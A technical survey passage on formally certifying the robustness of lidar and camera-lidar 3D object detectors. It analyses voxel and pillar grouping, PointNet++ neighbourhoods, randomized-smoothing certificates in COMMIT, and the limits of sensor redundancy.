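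SECOND divides the height as well. Yan and colleagues use voxels of the same size as VoxelNet's, which gives about 1.4 million voxels for the same area and a height of 4 m. The software goes through the points one by one, looks up each point's voxel in a table and creates the voxel if it does not exist yet. It stops when the number of voxels reaches a set limit, so points further down the list are lost. In a scan that reaches the limit, the result therefore depends on the order of the points, and a single displaced point that creates an extra voxel can end the process earlier. Each voxel holds at most 35 points for detecting cars and 45 for pedestrians and cyclists.

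Once each occupied voxel has its features, a sparse convolution computes, for one output position j,

**output(j) = sum of W(i − j) · feature(i) over the occupied voxels i near j,**

where the weight matrix W depends only on the position of i relative to j. The software first builds a table, which Yan and colleagues call the rule, that lists which occupied voxel contributes to which output. An ordinary sparse convolution has an output wherever at least one occupied voxel lies under the filter. SECOND mostly uses submanifold convolutions, which have an output only where the voxel at the centre is itself occupied. This keeps the number of active positions from growing with every layer.

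### A two-millimetre step across a wall

Suppose a pillar extends from x = 0 to x = 0.16 m and contains three points, at x = 0.04 m, 0.06 m and 0.159 m. The next pillar is empty. The third point then moves 2 mm, to x = 0.161 m, which puts it in the next pillar.

| Quantity (m) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Third point, offset from its pillar's centre | 0.079 | −0.079 |
| Mean x of the first pillar | 0.086 | 0.050 |
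| First point, offset from the mean | −0.046 | −0.010 |
| Second point, offset from the mean | −0.026 | 0.010 |

When the third point crosses into an empty pillar, that pillar becomes occupied and the inputs for the first two points change, although neither has moved. Vertical offsets can jump further than horizontal ones because pillars are not divided by height. If the first two points lie on the ground and the third lies on a car roof 1.5 m higher, the mean height in the first pillar drops by half a metre when the third point leaves.

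A linear relaxation cannot bound such a jump tightly, because the band between the two bounding lines stays at least as tall as the jump, however short the interval. Around a smooth curve, the band narrows quickly as the interval shrinks, which is why splitting worked so well for rotations. Cutting the interval exactly at the wall removes the problem for one point, but every combination of sides for all the points then becomes a separate case.

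Submanifold convolution adds another jump because it computes outputs only at occupied voxels. For example, a filter with weights 1, 2 and 1 might be applied to a row of voxels in which only one is occupied, with a feature of 3. The empty voxel beside it has no output, which counts as 0 in later layers. If a point enters that voxel and gives it a feature of only 0.01, its output becomes 3 + 2 · 0.01 = 3.02. The feature has hardly changed, but the output jumps by about 3 because it now includes the neighbour's feature.

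Training methods can work around the missing derivative. *Adaptive LiDAR Scanning* (2025), which trains a network to choose where a lidar should scan, calls ordinary voxel assignment "inherently non-differentiable". Its method sends each point an approximate gradient from the voxel with the nearest centre. This makes the whole system trainable, but the forward computation still uses the usual assignment, so its output still jumps and a proof must account for the jumps.

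### How many points can change cell

Whether these jumps matter depends on how many points lie close to a cell wall. Suppose each coordinate may be wrong by up to 2 cm, an assumed value for lidar error, and the points are spread uniformly within their cells. Along an axis with cells of width w, a point cannot cross a wall if it lies more than 2 cm from both walls. The probability of this is 1 − 0.04/w. Multiplying the probabilities for each divided axis gives the share of points that cannot change cell. For pillars, this is 0.75 × 0.75, or 56.25%.

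| Cells | Points that can change cell | Out of 20,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, 0.16 × 0.16 m | 43.75% | 8,750 |
| SECOND as published, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.4 m | 42.4% | 8,480 |
| Finer voxels, 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 m | 97.6% | 19,520 |

The finer voxels come from *AEPF*, a later camera-lidar detector that uses SECOND's sparse convolutions on a grid of 1,600 × 1,408 × 40 voxels. With voxels this small, almost no point can be assigned to a single voxel with certainty.

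The 2 cm box overstates range error, which moves a point only along its laser beam. For a nearly horizontal beam, an error of 2 cm either way can move 25% to 32% of the points into a different pillar, depending on the beam's direction, and about 80% into a different voxel on the finer grid.

A certificate could also be limited to displacements too small for any point to reach a pillar wall. A scan of 20,000 points has 40,000 horizontal coordinates, and some point will almost always lie very close to a wall, so the largest displacement that leaves every point in its pillar is typically about 1.4 micrometres. For the 20 points of a distant pedestrian alone, it is about 1.4 mm. Both are far below the assumed error of 2 cm.

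### Neighbourhoods in PointNet++

Detectors that group points by distance instead of using a grid have a similar problem. Qi and colleagues designed PointNet++ to capture local detail that PointNet misses. On ModelNet40 with 1,024 points, it reached 90.7% accuracy, 1.5 percentage points more than the full PointNet. Each level of the network has three stages.

Farthest-point sampling chooses the centres of the neighbourhoods. Starting from one point, it repeatedly adds the point farthest from all those chosen so far. A search then finds the neighbours of each centre, taking either up to a maximum number of points within a fixed radius or a fixed number of nearest points. A small PointNet processes each neighbourhood, using coordinates measured from its centre. The next level treats the centres as its points and repeats the process.

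A small movement of one point can make farthest-point sampling choose a centre on the opposite side of an object. Suppose the two points farthest from the first centre lie 1.00 m to its right and 0.99 m to its left. The second centre is the point on the right. If that point moves 2 cm closer, the second centre is instead the point on the left, almost 2 m away. Later choices depend on earlier ones, so they may change too. To rule this out when choosing 512 centres, a verifier would have to prove at each of 511 steps that the same point remains the farthest, but on evenly sampled surfaces many candidates are nearly equally far away.

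The result of the neighbour search can also change abruptly when points move slightly. If the centre and another point can each move by 2 cm along every axis, the distance between them can change by up to 6.9 cm. With a search radius of 20 cm, a neighbour 14 cm away may then fall outside, and a point 26 cm away may come in. Gaining a neighbour can raise any of the local maxima, and losing one can lower them.

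*The Devils in the Point Clouds* (2021) compares nearest-neighbour and fixed-radius search in a related network. Nearest-neighbour search reaches much further in a sparse cloud than in a dense one, whereas a fixed radius keeps the region the same size. The fixed radius also helps a proof because it bounds each neighbour's coordinates relative to the centre, even if the set of neighbours is uncertain. But when the radius contains too many points, the method tested in the paper selects some of them at random. The network's output can therefore differ between runs on the same cloud, so a certificate must either fix the random choice or hold for every choice. The same applies to PointPillars when a pillar exceeds its cap.

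These jumps need not change the prediction. Qi and colleagues randomly reduced ModelNet40 clouds from 1,024 points to 256. A version of PointNet++ that combines neighbourhoods of several sizes and was trained on clouds with missing points lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, even though many of its neighbourhoods must have changed completely. This suggests that a network can be robust even when its grouping is uncertain, although the experiment tested only random deletions.

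Some detectors combine both kinds of grouping. *LiDAR Sensor Parameter Augmentation and Data-Driven Influence Analysis on Deep-Learning-Based People Detection* describes PV-RCNN as processing voxels with sparse convolutions and selecting key points by farthest-point sampling. A proof for PV-RCNN would have to handle both operations.

### What the possible treatments cost

Enumeration means going through every possible assignment of points to pillars and proving each case separately. Within each case, the first stage of PointPillars is continuous, so bound propagation works as it does for PointNet. With 20,000 points and a perturbation of ±2 cm, about 7,500 points lie near one pillar wall and have two possible pillars, while 1,250 lie near a corner and have four. This gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible assignments, far too many to check one by one.

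For 20 points on a pedestrian, the same shares give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, assignments. Checking them all at 3DCertify's 76 seconds per proof would take about 22 hours. This count leaves out the road points around the pedestrian, which also influence the detection. A nearby car with 400 points has about 2²⁰⁰ assignments.

**Integer constraints** describe all assignments in a single problem. For each point and each cell it can reach, a variable b is 1 if the point is in the cell and 0 otherwise. Each point's variables must sum to 1, and b = 1 forces the point's coordinates to lie within that cell. The scan above needs about 20,000 such variables. A solver can discard many assignments together, but its running time grows exponentially in the worst case. The offset from the mean adds difficulty because it divides an uncertain sum by an uncertain number of points. Lorenz and colleagues considered point-cloud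 networks too complex for exact integer methods even without uncertain cells.

Work on graph networks, such as Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska's constraint solver, comes closer to this problem, since a neighbourhood in PointNet++ resembles a set of edges from a centre to its neighbours. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) cites another verifier for graph networks, which allows both the node features and the graph structure to be uncertain. In a point cloud, however, the coordinates determine the edges. Treating coordinates and edges as independent would be sound, but the proof would have to cover neighbourhoods that no displacement of the points can produce.

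**Interval features** avoid the combinations. For each cell, a verifier separates the points that must stay inside from those that may be inside. The lower bound on a feature's maximum uses only the points that must stay inside, and the upper bound uses all of them. If no point must stay inside, the cell may be empty, so the lower bound falls to zero.

Bounding each cell separately is fast and sound, but it ignores that a point is in exactly one cell. Suppose one point can lie in either of two otherwise empty pillars and gives whichever it occupies a feature of 2. The two features always sum to 2, but each has the interval [0, 2], so the computed interval for the sum is [0, 4]. If the network reports a car whenever the sum exceeds 1, the verifier cannot certify the detection, even though it never changes.

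Such pillars are common. Under the uniform model, there is a 44% chance that a pillar with one point could become empty, and a 19% chance for a pillar with two. On the finer grid, even in a voxel with ten points, there is a 78% chance that the points could each leave. The verifier also has to include empty voxels that points might enter, so sparse convolution loses much of its speed advantage.

**Soft assignment** changes the network itself. Each point could contribute to its four nearest pillars, with each weight falling to zero before the point stops contributing to that pillar. The features would then not jump when a point crosses a pillar wall, but they could still change quickly. If the weight falls linearly over one cell width, a 2 cm shift along one axis can change it by 0.125 with pillars and by 0.4 with 5 cm voxels. Each weight multiplies a feature that depends on the same coordinates,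 so certification requires product bounds like those for T-Nets. Submanifold convolution would also have to be removed, because its output jumps as soon as a voxel becomes occupied, however small the weight. The new network would need training and might detect less accurately, and the certificate would not cover the original detector.

**Smoothing the whole network** requires no analysis of the grouping, and *COMMIT* (2024) applies it to detectors including SECOND. However, certifying against independent displacement of many points requires a lot of noise. Moving every coordinate of 20,000 points by 2 cm moves the cloud a Euclidean distance of 0.02 · √60,000, or 4.9 m. With 10,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, the certified radius is at most about 3.2σ, so σ would have to be at least 1.5 m, which would scatter a pedestrian's points over several metres. If only the pedestrian's own 20 points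 may move, the distance is 15 cm and a σ of about 5 cm could be enough.

Tumlin and colleagues offer another sampling method, based on conformal inference, which uses test runs to estimate the set of outputs a network can produce. Unlike smoothing, it analyses the base network itself. They tested it on three properties of TinyYOLO, an image detector, and verified each in about two minutes. The method gives at least 99.9% confidence that a new input from the same distribution has at least a 99.9% probability of producing an output inside the estimated set. However, an attacker could search for one of the exceptions instead of drawing inputs at random.

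### Three-dimensional convolutions on fixed grids

Deterministic verifiers can already handle three-dimensional convolutions if the grid doesn't depend on the input. Tumlin and colleagues' tool, NNV3, represents a set of three-dimensional inputs as

**x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ,**

where c is the original input, each vᵢ is an array of the same size that describes one way it can change, and linear constraints limit the numbers αᵢ. They call this set a VolumeStar. A convolution is linear apart from its constant term, so the tool can apply it to c and to every vᵢ separately and obtain the exact output set. Approximation begins only at the nonlinear layers.

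In a medical scan, the position of every voxel is fixed and only its measured value is uncertain. VeriVITAL's tutorial *Medical Imaging* covers this case by giving the value of each voxel in an MRI or CT volume a lower and an upper bound. In a lidar detector, a point's coordinates are uncertain, so the point can cross a voxel boundary and change a different entry of the array.

Tumlin and colleagues tested VolumeStar on short videos of handwritten digits, with four frames stacked as the third dimension. They certified seven of ten videos whether every pixel could change by 1/255, 2/255 or 3/255 of its range. Each took about 36 seconds on average, and the method could not decide the other three. Stuart (2025), in *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation*, uses a similar representation to bound the output of a 3D U-Net, a network that labels each voxel of a medical image. Stuart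 runs the tensor operations on graphics processors to cope with the size.

These fixed-grid results appear to be the closest deterministic ones. As of October 2026, no published deterministic certificate against displaced points seems to exist for a voxel, pillar or PointNet++ network itself. Lorenz and colleagues left PointNet++ to future advances in verification, and Mu and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues also tested their later verifiers on versions of PointNet. In Tumlin and colleagues' comparison of verification tools, only their own tool supports three-dimensional data, and its listed layers include neither voxel assignment nor sparse convolution. Zhang and colleagues' deterministic guarantee for PointCert would hold with PointNet++ inside it, but the guarantee covers only PointCert's vote.

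Some changes to a lidar scan leave each point in the same pillar or voxel. In PointPillars, a change in reflectance cannot move a point into another pillar, and neither can a purely vertical displacement that keeps the point within the accepted height range. In both cases the first stage contains only linear layers, ReLUs and small maxima, all of which DeepPoly can bound. In SECOND, points would also stay in the same voxels under a change in reflectance, but a vertical displacement of up to 2 cm could move 10% of them into another voxel.

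Size would then be the main difficulty. The pseudo-image for cars contains about 14 million values (220,000 × 64), while the four-frame videos have a few thousand. A proof about a single box could at least leave out the parts of the pseudo-image that cannot influence that box.

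## Certificates for camera-lidar fusion when the scene changes

A verifier has even more to bound in a fusion detector than in a lidar detector, because a fusion detector adds a network for the camera image and combines its output with the lidar data. Randomized smoothing avoids this analysis because it only needs to run the detector. *COMMIT*, by Huang, Chu and colleagues, uses randomized smoothing to certify camera-lidar detectors when the car ahead turns or moves further away. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in the AAAI proceedings in April 2025, with a fifth detector added. Huang and colleagues call COMMIT the first certification framework for multi-sensor fusion systems. *MMCert* (2024) makes a similar claim for multi-modal models in general, but it covers a different kind of change.

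### One angle changes both inputs

When the car ahead turns by an angle θ, the camera records a new image x(θ) and the lidar a new scan p(θ). An attacker may choose any θ in the allowed range, but the image and the scan must then both show the car at that angle. COMMIT certifies two properties for the whole range:

- **Detection:** the smoothed detector reports a car with a confidence of at least 0.8.
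- **Position:** its box for the car has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box. Other thresholds are possible.

Each property has its own certificate. The detection certificate uses the highest confidence of any box labelled as a car, wherever that box is. This hardly matters in the test scenes, which have one leading car. On a busy road, a second car could keep the confidence high even if the network stopped detecting the first.

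*TSS* (2021), an earlier smoothing framework for semantic transformations, needs a formula for the transformation, but no such formula exists for how a lidar scan changes when the scanned car turns. COMMIT needs only the image and scan for each angle, so Huang and colleagues take them from a driving simulator.

### The median of noisy detections

COMMIT adds Gaussian noise to the image and the point cloud, runs the detector, and repeats this many times. It then takes the median of each number in the output, such as the confidence or the length of the box. Chiang and colleagues proposed this method, median smoothing, for object detection in 2020. A median suits box coordinates because, unlike an average, it moves little when a few outputs are extreme.

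The noise has standard deviation σx for each value in the image and σp for each point coordinate. Suppose a change of the scene moves the image by a Euclidean distance of at most Mx and the point cloud by at most Mp. The median after the change is then at least as high as a lower percentile before it. For the q-th percentile in general, with q = 0.5 for the median, that lower percentile is

**q′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − √(Mx²/σx² + Mp²/σp²)).**

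The proof first rescales the point coordinates by σx/σp, so the noise has the same standard deviation everywhere. It then treats "the output is at most t" as one class and "the output is above t" as the other, and applies the argument behind the usual smoothing radius. Let t be the q′ percentile before the change, so the output is at most t with probability q′. After the change, this probability is at most q. If q is one half, at most half of the outputs can be t or lower, so the median is at least t. The same argument in the other direction gives an upper bound.

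For example, suppose Mx/σx = 0.8 and Mp/σp = 0.6. The combined distance is √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1 standard deviation, and Φ(−1) is 0.159. The median after the change is therefore between the 15.9th and 84.1st percentiles from before it. If 84.1% of the noisy runs before the change gave a confidence above 0.83, the smoothed confidence stays at 0.83 or higher. A change in the image alone could lower the median no further than the 21.2nd percentile, and a change in the scan alone no further than the 27.4th.

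Separate noise levels are useful because pixel values and coordinates have different units. Doubling σp in this example halves Mp/σp to 0.3 and raises the guaranteed percentile from 15.9 to 19.6. But the extra noise may make the detector less accurate, so each sensor has its own best level. Huang and colleagues didn't test different levels for the two sensors, since they set σx = σp, at 0.25 for rotation and 0.5 for shifting.

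A finite number of runs only estimates the 15.9th percentile, so a safe bound has to use a lower result. COMMIT allows a 5% chance of error per scene and divides it among 600 steps, or 1 in 12,000 for each. At that level, the safe bound from 1,000 runs is around the 117th-lowest result instead of the 159th. If the combined distance exceeds about 2.35 standard deviations, even the lowest of the 1,000 results is too high to be a safe bound, so the step has no certificate.

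The preprint's pseudocode, read literally, searches the wrong tail of the binomial distribution and would choose around the 204th-lowest result, which is not a safe lower bound. This may be only a mistake in the printed version, but if the software does the same, its certificates are too optimistic.

### Covering the range with rendered scenes

A turn of 30° changes the image and scan too much for a single bound, so COMMIT divides the range from −30° to 30° into 600 steps of 0.1°. The simulator renders the scene at the start and end of each step, and COMMIT computes the distance between the two images and between the two scans. It then runs the detector on 1,000 noisy copies of the first rendering and computes the shifted percentile. The lowest result over all steps is the certified confidence for the whole range.

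The theorem defines Mx as the greatest distance from any image in the range to the nearest image on the grid, and defines Mp the same way for scans. Because the two are defined separately, the nearest image and the nearest scan could belong to different angles, and the proof would then fail. COMMIT's actual calculation avoids this problem by comparing both inputs with the same end of the same step.

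Because two renderings don't show what happens between them, COMMIT relies on what Huang and colleagues call the fine partition assumption. Under this assumption, no two images within a small enough step differ by more than the images at its two ends, and the same holds for scans. Their intuitive reason is that over a tiny range the difference should grow in proportion to the angle, but they write that the assumption is hard to prove.

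Instead, they checked it with examples. At six places in the simulated town, they chose rotation intervals of 0.06°, rendered images at random pairs of angles inside each interval, and compared the distance between each pair of images with the distance between the images at the interval's ends. The images at the ends were always furthest apart. They did the same for shifting, with intervals of 0.07. These samples can't rule out an exception between the tested angles.

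The 0.1° rotation steps are wider than the tested 0.06°, but this seems to matter little. In another experiment on 15 scenes, Huang and colleagues used 600 steps for every range. For ±10°, this made each step 0.033°, well below the tested width, and every certified share stayed the same.

The reported check covers only images, which is a more serious gap. A lidar scan can break the assumption when a pulse briefly hits something thin. For example, a car aerial 2 m from the car's centre moves 3.5 mm when the car turns 0.1°. If the aerial is 3 mm thick and the simulator treats each pulse as a line without width, a pulse can hit the wall behind the car at the start and end of the turn but hit the aerial in between. The scans at the start and end would be almost identical, but a scan between them would have one point many metres from its position in those two.

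### From seven intervals to an IoU

For the position certificate, COMMIT applies the percentile bound to all seven parameters of the box: three for its centre, three for its size and one for its heading. This gives an interval for each, and the true worst-case box lies somewhere within all of them. COMMIT then divides the smallest possible overlap with the true box by the largest possible combined volume:

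1. It bounds the vertical overlap from the intervals for height and vertical position.
2. On the ground, it calculates where each corner of the smallest allowed box could be and draws one convex outline around all those positions.
3. It subtracts the part of this outline outside the true box from the area of the smallest box. The remainder is a lower bound on the ground overlap.
4. Multiplying the two overlaps gives the smallest shared volume. A similar calculation with the largest allowed box gives the largest combined volume.

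The third step is sound but pessimistic, because the outline extends beyond the true box on all sides at once, which no single box can do. Suppose a car is 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, with its size and height known exactly, its centre uncertain by 20 cm in both horizontal directions, and its heading uncertain by 5°. The outline measures 5.04 m by 2.59 m, or 13.03 m², of which 4.93 m² lie outside the true box. Subtracting this from the car's 8.1 m² leaves an overlap of 3.17 m² and an IoU bound of 0.24. The worst box that fits those intervals has an IoU of about 0.73.

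Even with an exact heading, an uncertainty of 15 cm in both directions lowers the bound to 0.6. In the rotation experiments, every detector's certified share fell to zero at an IoU threshold of about 0.6. KITTI requires an IoU of 0.7 for cars, so COMMIT has not certified any of these detectors at the usual standard.

The IoU bound also needs 14 percentile bounds, a lower and an upper one for each parameter, to hold at once in every step. The printed pseudocode divides the 5% chance of error among the steps but not among these 14 bounds, so it doesn't establish the stated 95% confidence. Correcting this would lower the largest usable distance only from 2.35 to about 2.26 standard deviations.

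### Five detectors in a simulated town

Huang and colleagues trained and tested the detectors in CARLA, an open driving simulator, using 5,000 frames from a single town. For certification, they placed the ego vehicle at 15 points in that town with one car in front. They varied the car's colour and added or removed buildings and pedestrians to produce 62 scenes for rotation. They made another 62 for shifting, in which the car's distance ranges from 10 m to 15 m in steps of 1 cm. Below 10 m, all the detectors worked well without any certificate, and at 15 m their performance dropped sharply.

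The comparison covers five detectors. MonoCon uses only the camera and SECOND only the lidar. CLOCs is a late-fusion system that combines candidate boxes from SECOND and an image detector, Faster R-CNN. FocalsConv and MVX-Net both bring image features into the lidar network. All five detected every car in the simulated scenes when nothing was rotated or shifted. These scenes are clearly easier than KITTI's real ones, on which MonoCon has an average precision of only 19.03%, compared with 78% to 86% for the others.

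Each entry below gives the certified detection rate at a confidence of 0.8, followed by the certified share with an IoU above 0.5, both in percent.

| Rotation | ±10° | ±15° | ±20° | ±25° | ±30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | 75.81 / 0 | 75.81 / 0 | 75.81 / 0 | 75.81 / 0 | 75.81 / 0 |
| SECOND | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| CLOCs | 88.71 / 100 | 66.13 / 87.10 | 50 / 69.35 | 50 / 67.74 | 50 / 53.23 |
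| FocalsConv | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| MVX-Net | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 99.71 / 0 |

| Shifting | 10–11 m | 10–12 m | 10–13 m | 10–14 m | 10–15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | 64.52 / 41.94 | 61.29 / 1.61 | 51.61 / 0 | 41.94 / 0 | 27.42 / 0 |
| SECOND | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| CLOCs | 67.74 / 79.03 | 66.13 / 51.61 | 64.52 / 48.39 | 62.90 / 48.39 | 61.29 / 48.39 |
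| FocalsConv | 54.84 / 0 | 4.84 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| MVX-Net | 100 / 0 | 98.39 / 0 | 98.39 / 0 | 96.77 / 0 | 85.48 / 0 |

At ±30°, FocalsConv provably reports a car in every scene, but no scene has a certificate for the position of its box. CLOCs is the only detector with both kinds of certificate at this range, for 31 and 33 of the 62 scenes. The paper doesn't report how many scenes have both, but the number must be between 2 and 31. A planner that requires both guarantees would therefore have them in at most half of the scenes.

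The best fusion detector is more robust than single-sensor models at the widest ranges, but current fusion models in general are not, contrary to what Huang and colleagues conclude. Camera-only MonoCon has more detection certificates than the fusion detector CLOCs at every rotation range from 15° upwards, and lidar-only SECOND has more position certificates than any fusion detector at ±15° and ±20°.

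SECOND's certified detection rates of 0% also depend on the confidence threshold. Lowering the required confidence from 0.8 to 0.5 raises its certified rate at ±30° from 0% to 62.90%, close to the 67.74% for CLOCs. The noise apparently lowers SECOND's confidence without making it miss the car. A designer could lower the threshold for a smoothed detector, but would then have to check how many false alarms this causes, which the certificates don't cover.

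The comparison between fusion detectors shows that how they combine the sensors matters. FocalsConv has the most detection certificates for rotation but almost none for shifting beyond 11 m. Huang and colleagues suspect that it depends heavily on image features. Their examples of failures are consistent with the idea that the sensors can complement each other. MonoCon lost a car turned by more than 20° in a scene where a puddle and distant trees had a similar colour, and SECOND failed when benches or grass were close to the car. Because these are individual scenes, they illustrate possible causes but don't establish them.

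The 62 scenes are also a narrow sample, since 40 of them come from the same four points in the town, with different colours and surroundings. Even if all 62 were independent, success in every one would show only that the true success rate in such scenes is above about 95%. Each certificate also has a probability of up to 5% of being wrong, so on average up to about three of the 62 could be false.

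### Failures of the detector and failures of the bound

A certified share of zero can mean either that the smoothed detector fails or that the bound is too loose to prove it works. To distinguish these cases, Huang and colleagues also searched for the worst angle in steps of 0.01°. The table gives the results at ±30°, again with detection first and IoU second.

| Detector | Base network, worst angle found | Smoothed network, worst angle found | Certified |
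|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | 32.26 / 0 | 80.65 / 3.23 | 75.81 / 0 |
| SECOND | 1.61 / 51.61 | 0 / 54.84 | 0 / 0 |
| CLOCs | 3.23 / 80.65 | 50 / 98.39 | 50 / 53.23 |
| FocalsConv | 98.39 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| MVX-Net | 3.23 / 75.81 | 93.55 / 100 | 99.71 / 0 |

For detection, most certified rates are close to the rates under attack, so the percentile bound is fairly tight. The gap is much larger for IoU. The search found no angle at which the IoU of MVX-Net's smoothed box fell below 0.5 in any scene, yet COMMIT certified none of the scenes, probably because its IoU formula is pessimistic. FocalsConv's certified rate of zero at ±30° reflects a real failure, since the search found an angle that pushed IoU below 0.5 in each of the 62 scenes. At ±10°, the search found no such angle in any scene, but COMMIT still certified none.

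Smoothing raises CLOCs' detection rate under attack from 3.23% to 50% at ±30° but lowers it from 100% to 50% at ±20°. At ±20°, a vehicle using smoothed CLOCs would therefore gain a guarantee but lose detections that the base network makes at every angle tested.

More noise can improve certified detection for some models. When σ is raised from 0.25 to 0.5 for both sensors, CLOCs' certified detection at ±30° rises from 50% to 79.03%, while MonoCon's falls from 75.81% to 30.65%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to CLOCs being more stable under noise than the other models.

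Some of the published figures contradict each other. The 99.71% for MVX-Net can't be a certified rate, because a certificate is a lower bound and the attack had already reduced detection to 93.55%, so the certified rate can't be higher than that. The 99.71% also doesn't correspond to any number of scenes, since 61 out of 62 is 98.39% and 62 out of 62 is 100%.

The paper's text gives fusion's advantage in certified detection at ±30° as 25.19 percentage points, but the table gives 100 − 75.81, or 24.19. The abstract lists the advantage as "at most" 48.39%, while an earlier abstract on a co-author's website has "at least". Neither matches the table, where fusion leads the better single-sensor detector by 67.74 points for IoU at ±25° and trails it at ±20°.

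Two other inconsistencies affect the single-sensor results. The main table lists a certified IoU above 0.5 for SECOND in all 62 scenes at ±10°, but an experiment in the preprint's appendix with the same settings lists it in none of 15 scenes. For shifting, MonoCon has the same rates under attack with and without smoothing in all ten entries, which is hard to explain if one version adds strong noise to every pixel. These problems don't affect the theorems, but they make small differences between detectors unreliable.

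### How far apart are two scans?

Mp is the Euclidean distance between two scans, so calculating it requires pairing each point in one with a point in the other. The paper describes a scan as an unordered set of N points, with the same N before and after the change, but two scans from a simulator usually contain different numbers of points. Neither the published paper nor the preprint, which includes the proofs and pseudocode, explains how Huang and colleagues paired the points. They promised to release their code, but it does not appear to be public.

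Comparing the points measured by the same pulse can make the bound useless. Suppose a pulse hits the edge of the car at the start of a step and a wall 10 m behind it at the end. This point alone contributes 10 m to Mp. With coordinates in metres and σp = 0.25, Mp/σp is at least 40, so the guaranteed percentile is at most Φ(−40), which is effectively zero. With 1,000 runs, a single jump of only 59 cm prevents a certificate for the step.

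Such jumps are unavoidable when a car turns. In the earlier rescanning example, a 30° turn raised the number of pulses in one row that hit the car from about 26 to 49, so at least 23 pulses must switch from hitting the background to hitting the car somewhere in that range of angles. Every step needs its own certificate, so one such jump is enough to leave the scene uncertified.

If the detector ignores the order of the points, one can pair them in whatever way gives the smallest distance, but this doesn't reduce the distance enough. With no points between the car and the wall, some pair still has to span the 10 m. If points on the road fill the gap at intervals of 10 cm, each can be paired with the next, which replaces one 10 m jump with 100 jumps of 10 cm. Their combined Euclidean distance is √(100 · 0.1²) = 1 m, or 4 standard deviations, which is still well above the limit of 2.35.

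Alternatively, the software may have moved the same car points rigidly instead of using a new scan. A turn of 0.1° moves a point at the corner of the car by about 4 mm. Even 1,000 such points would produce a distance of only 13 cm, or about half a standard deviation, which fits the many certificates in the table. But COMMIT would then certify only rotated copies of the old scan, as the rotation certificates for PointNet do. The paper's description suggests otherwise, since Huang and colleagues placed the car at different angles in the simulator and stress that no formula describes the change.

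The certified 100% for FocalsConv requires the combined distance to stay below 2.35 standard deviations in all 600 steps of all 62 scenes. Comparing the lidar data pulse by pulse would almost certainly give a larger distance. How to pair the points is also unclear for shifting, because a car that moves away is hit by fewer pulses and exposes more background. Until the pairing is known, nobody can check what the certificates for the four detectors with lidar input cover. MonoCon's certificates don't depend on the pairing.

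The small images may also have made the camera side easier to certify. They are 64 × 87 pixels, while a KITTI image is about 1,242 × 375, or 84 times as many pixels. If every pixel changed by the same amount, the Euclidean distance would be about nine times larger at KITTI's resolution. A detector might tolerate stronger noise on larger images, which would partly offset this, but Huang and colleagues tested only the small size.

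### Running the smoothed detector in a car

Certifying one scene against rotation takes 600,000 runs of the detector (600 · 1,000). At SECOND's published speed of 20 runs per second, that is more than eight hours on one processor. Huang and colleagues reply that certification happens before deployment and that running the smoothed detector afterwards is efficient. They also expect further research to reduce the computation needed.

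The first part of this defence is sound, but the second is doubtful. The guarantee covers the median, so the vehicle has to compute a median for every frame. At 1,000 noisy copies per frame and 10 frames per second, the detector has to run 10,000 times per second. That would take 500 processors running SECOND at its published speed, or about 160 running the faster PointPillars. The fusion detectors also have to process an image in each run.

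Fewer copies would make this more practical. The median of 100 runs lies above the true 34.5th percentile with a probability of about 99.9%. COMMIT could certify that percentile instead of the true median by setting q to 0.345, which uses 0.4 standard deviations of the allowed distance. The vehicle would then need 1,000 runs per second, which would take 50 processors with SECOND. This is still a heavy load, and the 0.1% chance that the median falls below that percentile applies to each of the 36,000 frames in an hour.

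COMMIT can only certify a detector before deployment, because it needs renderings of the same scene at every angle it tests, and a vehicle on the road has only the image and scan it has just recorded. Its guarantees therefore apply to the 62 simulated scenes and not to a new street. If the premises hold, the guarantees cover every angle between the ones tested, so they can serve as a demanding test of a detector. By contrast, an ordinary smoothing certificate for small displacements needs only the current input.

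No replication of COMMIT is easy to find, nor is any certificate from 2025 or 2026 for an object that moves in both sensors' views. Recent work has mostly tried to make fusion more robust without proofs. *SARFusion* (2026) keeps separate branches for the camera, the lidar and their combination, and chooses among them for each object by how reliable they seem. One could run COMMIT unchanged on such a detector, but if the noise made the detector switch between branches that place the car differently, the intervals for the box would widen. The IoU bound is already too loose for intervals of 20 cm.

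## Guarantees when one of two sensors is corrupted

COMMIT assumes that both sensors work and record the same car at the same angle. But designers also add a second sensor in case the first one fails or an attacker manipulates it. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, describe fusion as a generally recognised defence against attacks, because each sensor provides extra information for checking the other. Whether this redundancy makes perception safe depends on how much of the input may change. For a fusion network f with image x and point cloud p, there are three cases:

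- **Bounded change to both sensors.** The output must stay correct for every image within a stated distance of x combined with every point cloud within a stated distance of p.
- **Bounded change to one sensor.** Only x or only p changes, within a stated limit. A certificate for bounded changes to both sensors also covers this case if the limits are the same.
- **Arbitrary corruption of one unknown sensor.** A fault or an attacker replaces either x or p with any data at all, and the network doesn't know which.

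No network with two sensors can withstand arbitrary corruption of one of them, the kind of corruption people usually have in mind when they expect a second sensor to make a car safe.

### Why two sensors are not enough

Scene A is a street with a pedestrian, and scene B is the same street without one. The network could receive the image from A and the lidar scan from B.

1. This input could come from scene A with a corrupted lidar. The camera is intact, so the network must report the pedestrian.
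2. The same input could come from scene B with a corrupted camera. The lidar is intact, so the network must report an empty street.
3. The network gives only one output for this input, so it is wrong in one of the two cases.

The proof applies to any network, however it is designed or trained. It also shows that any two scenes with this guarantee must have the same correct output. For example, a network that never reports anything has the guarantee for every empty street but for no street with a pedestrian. Random choices don't help either, because the probabilities of the two answers add up to at most 1, so the network is right at most half the time in one of the two cases.

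The proof has several premises, and a system can avoid the conclusion by giving one of them up.

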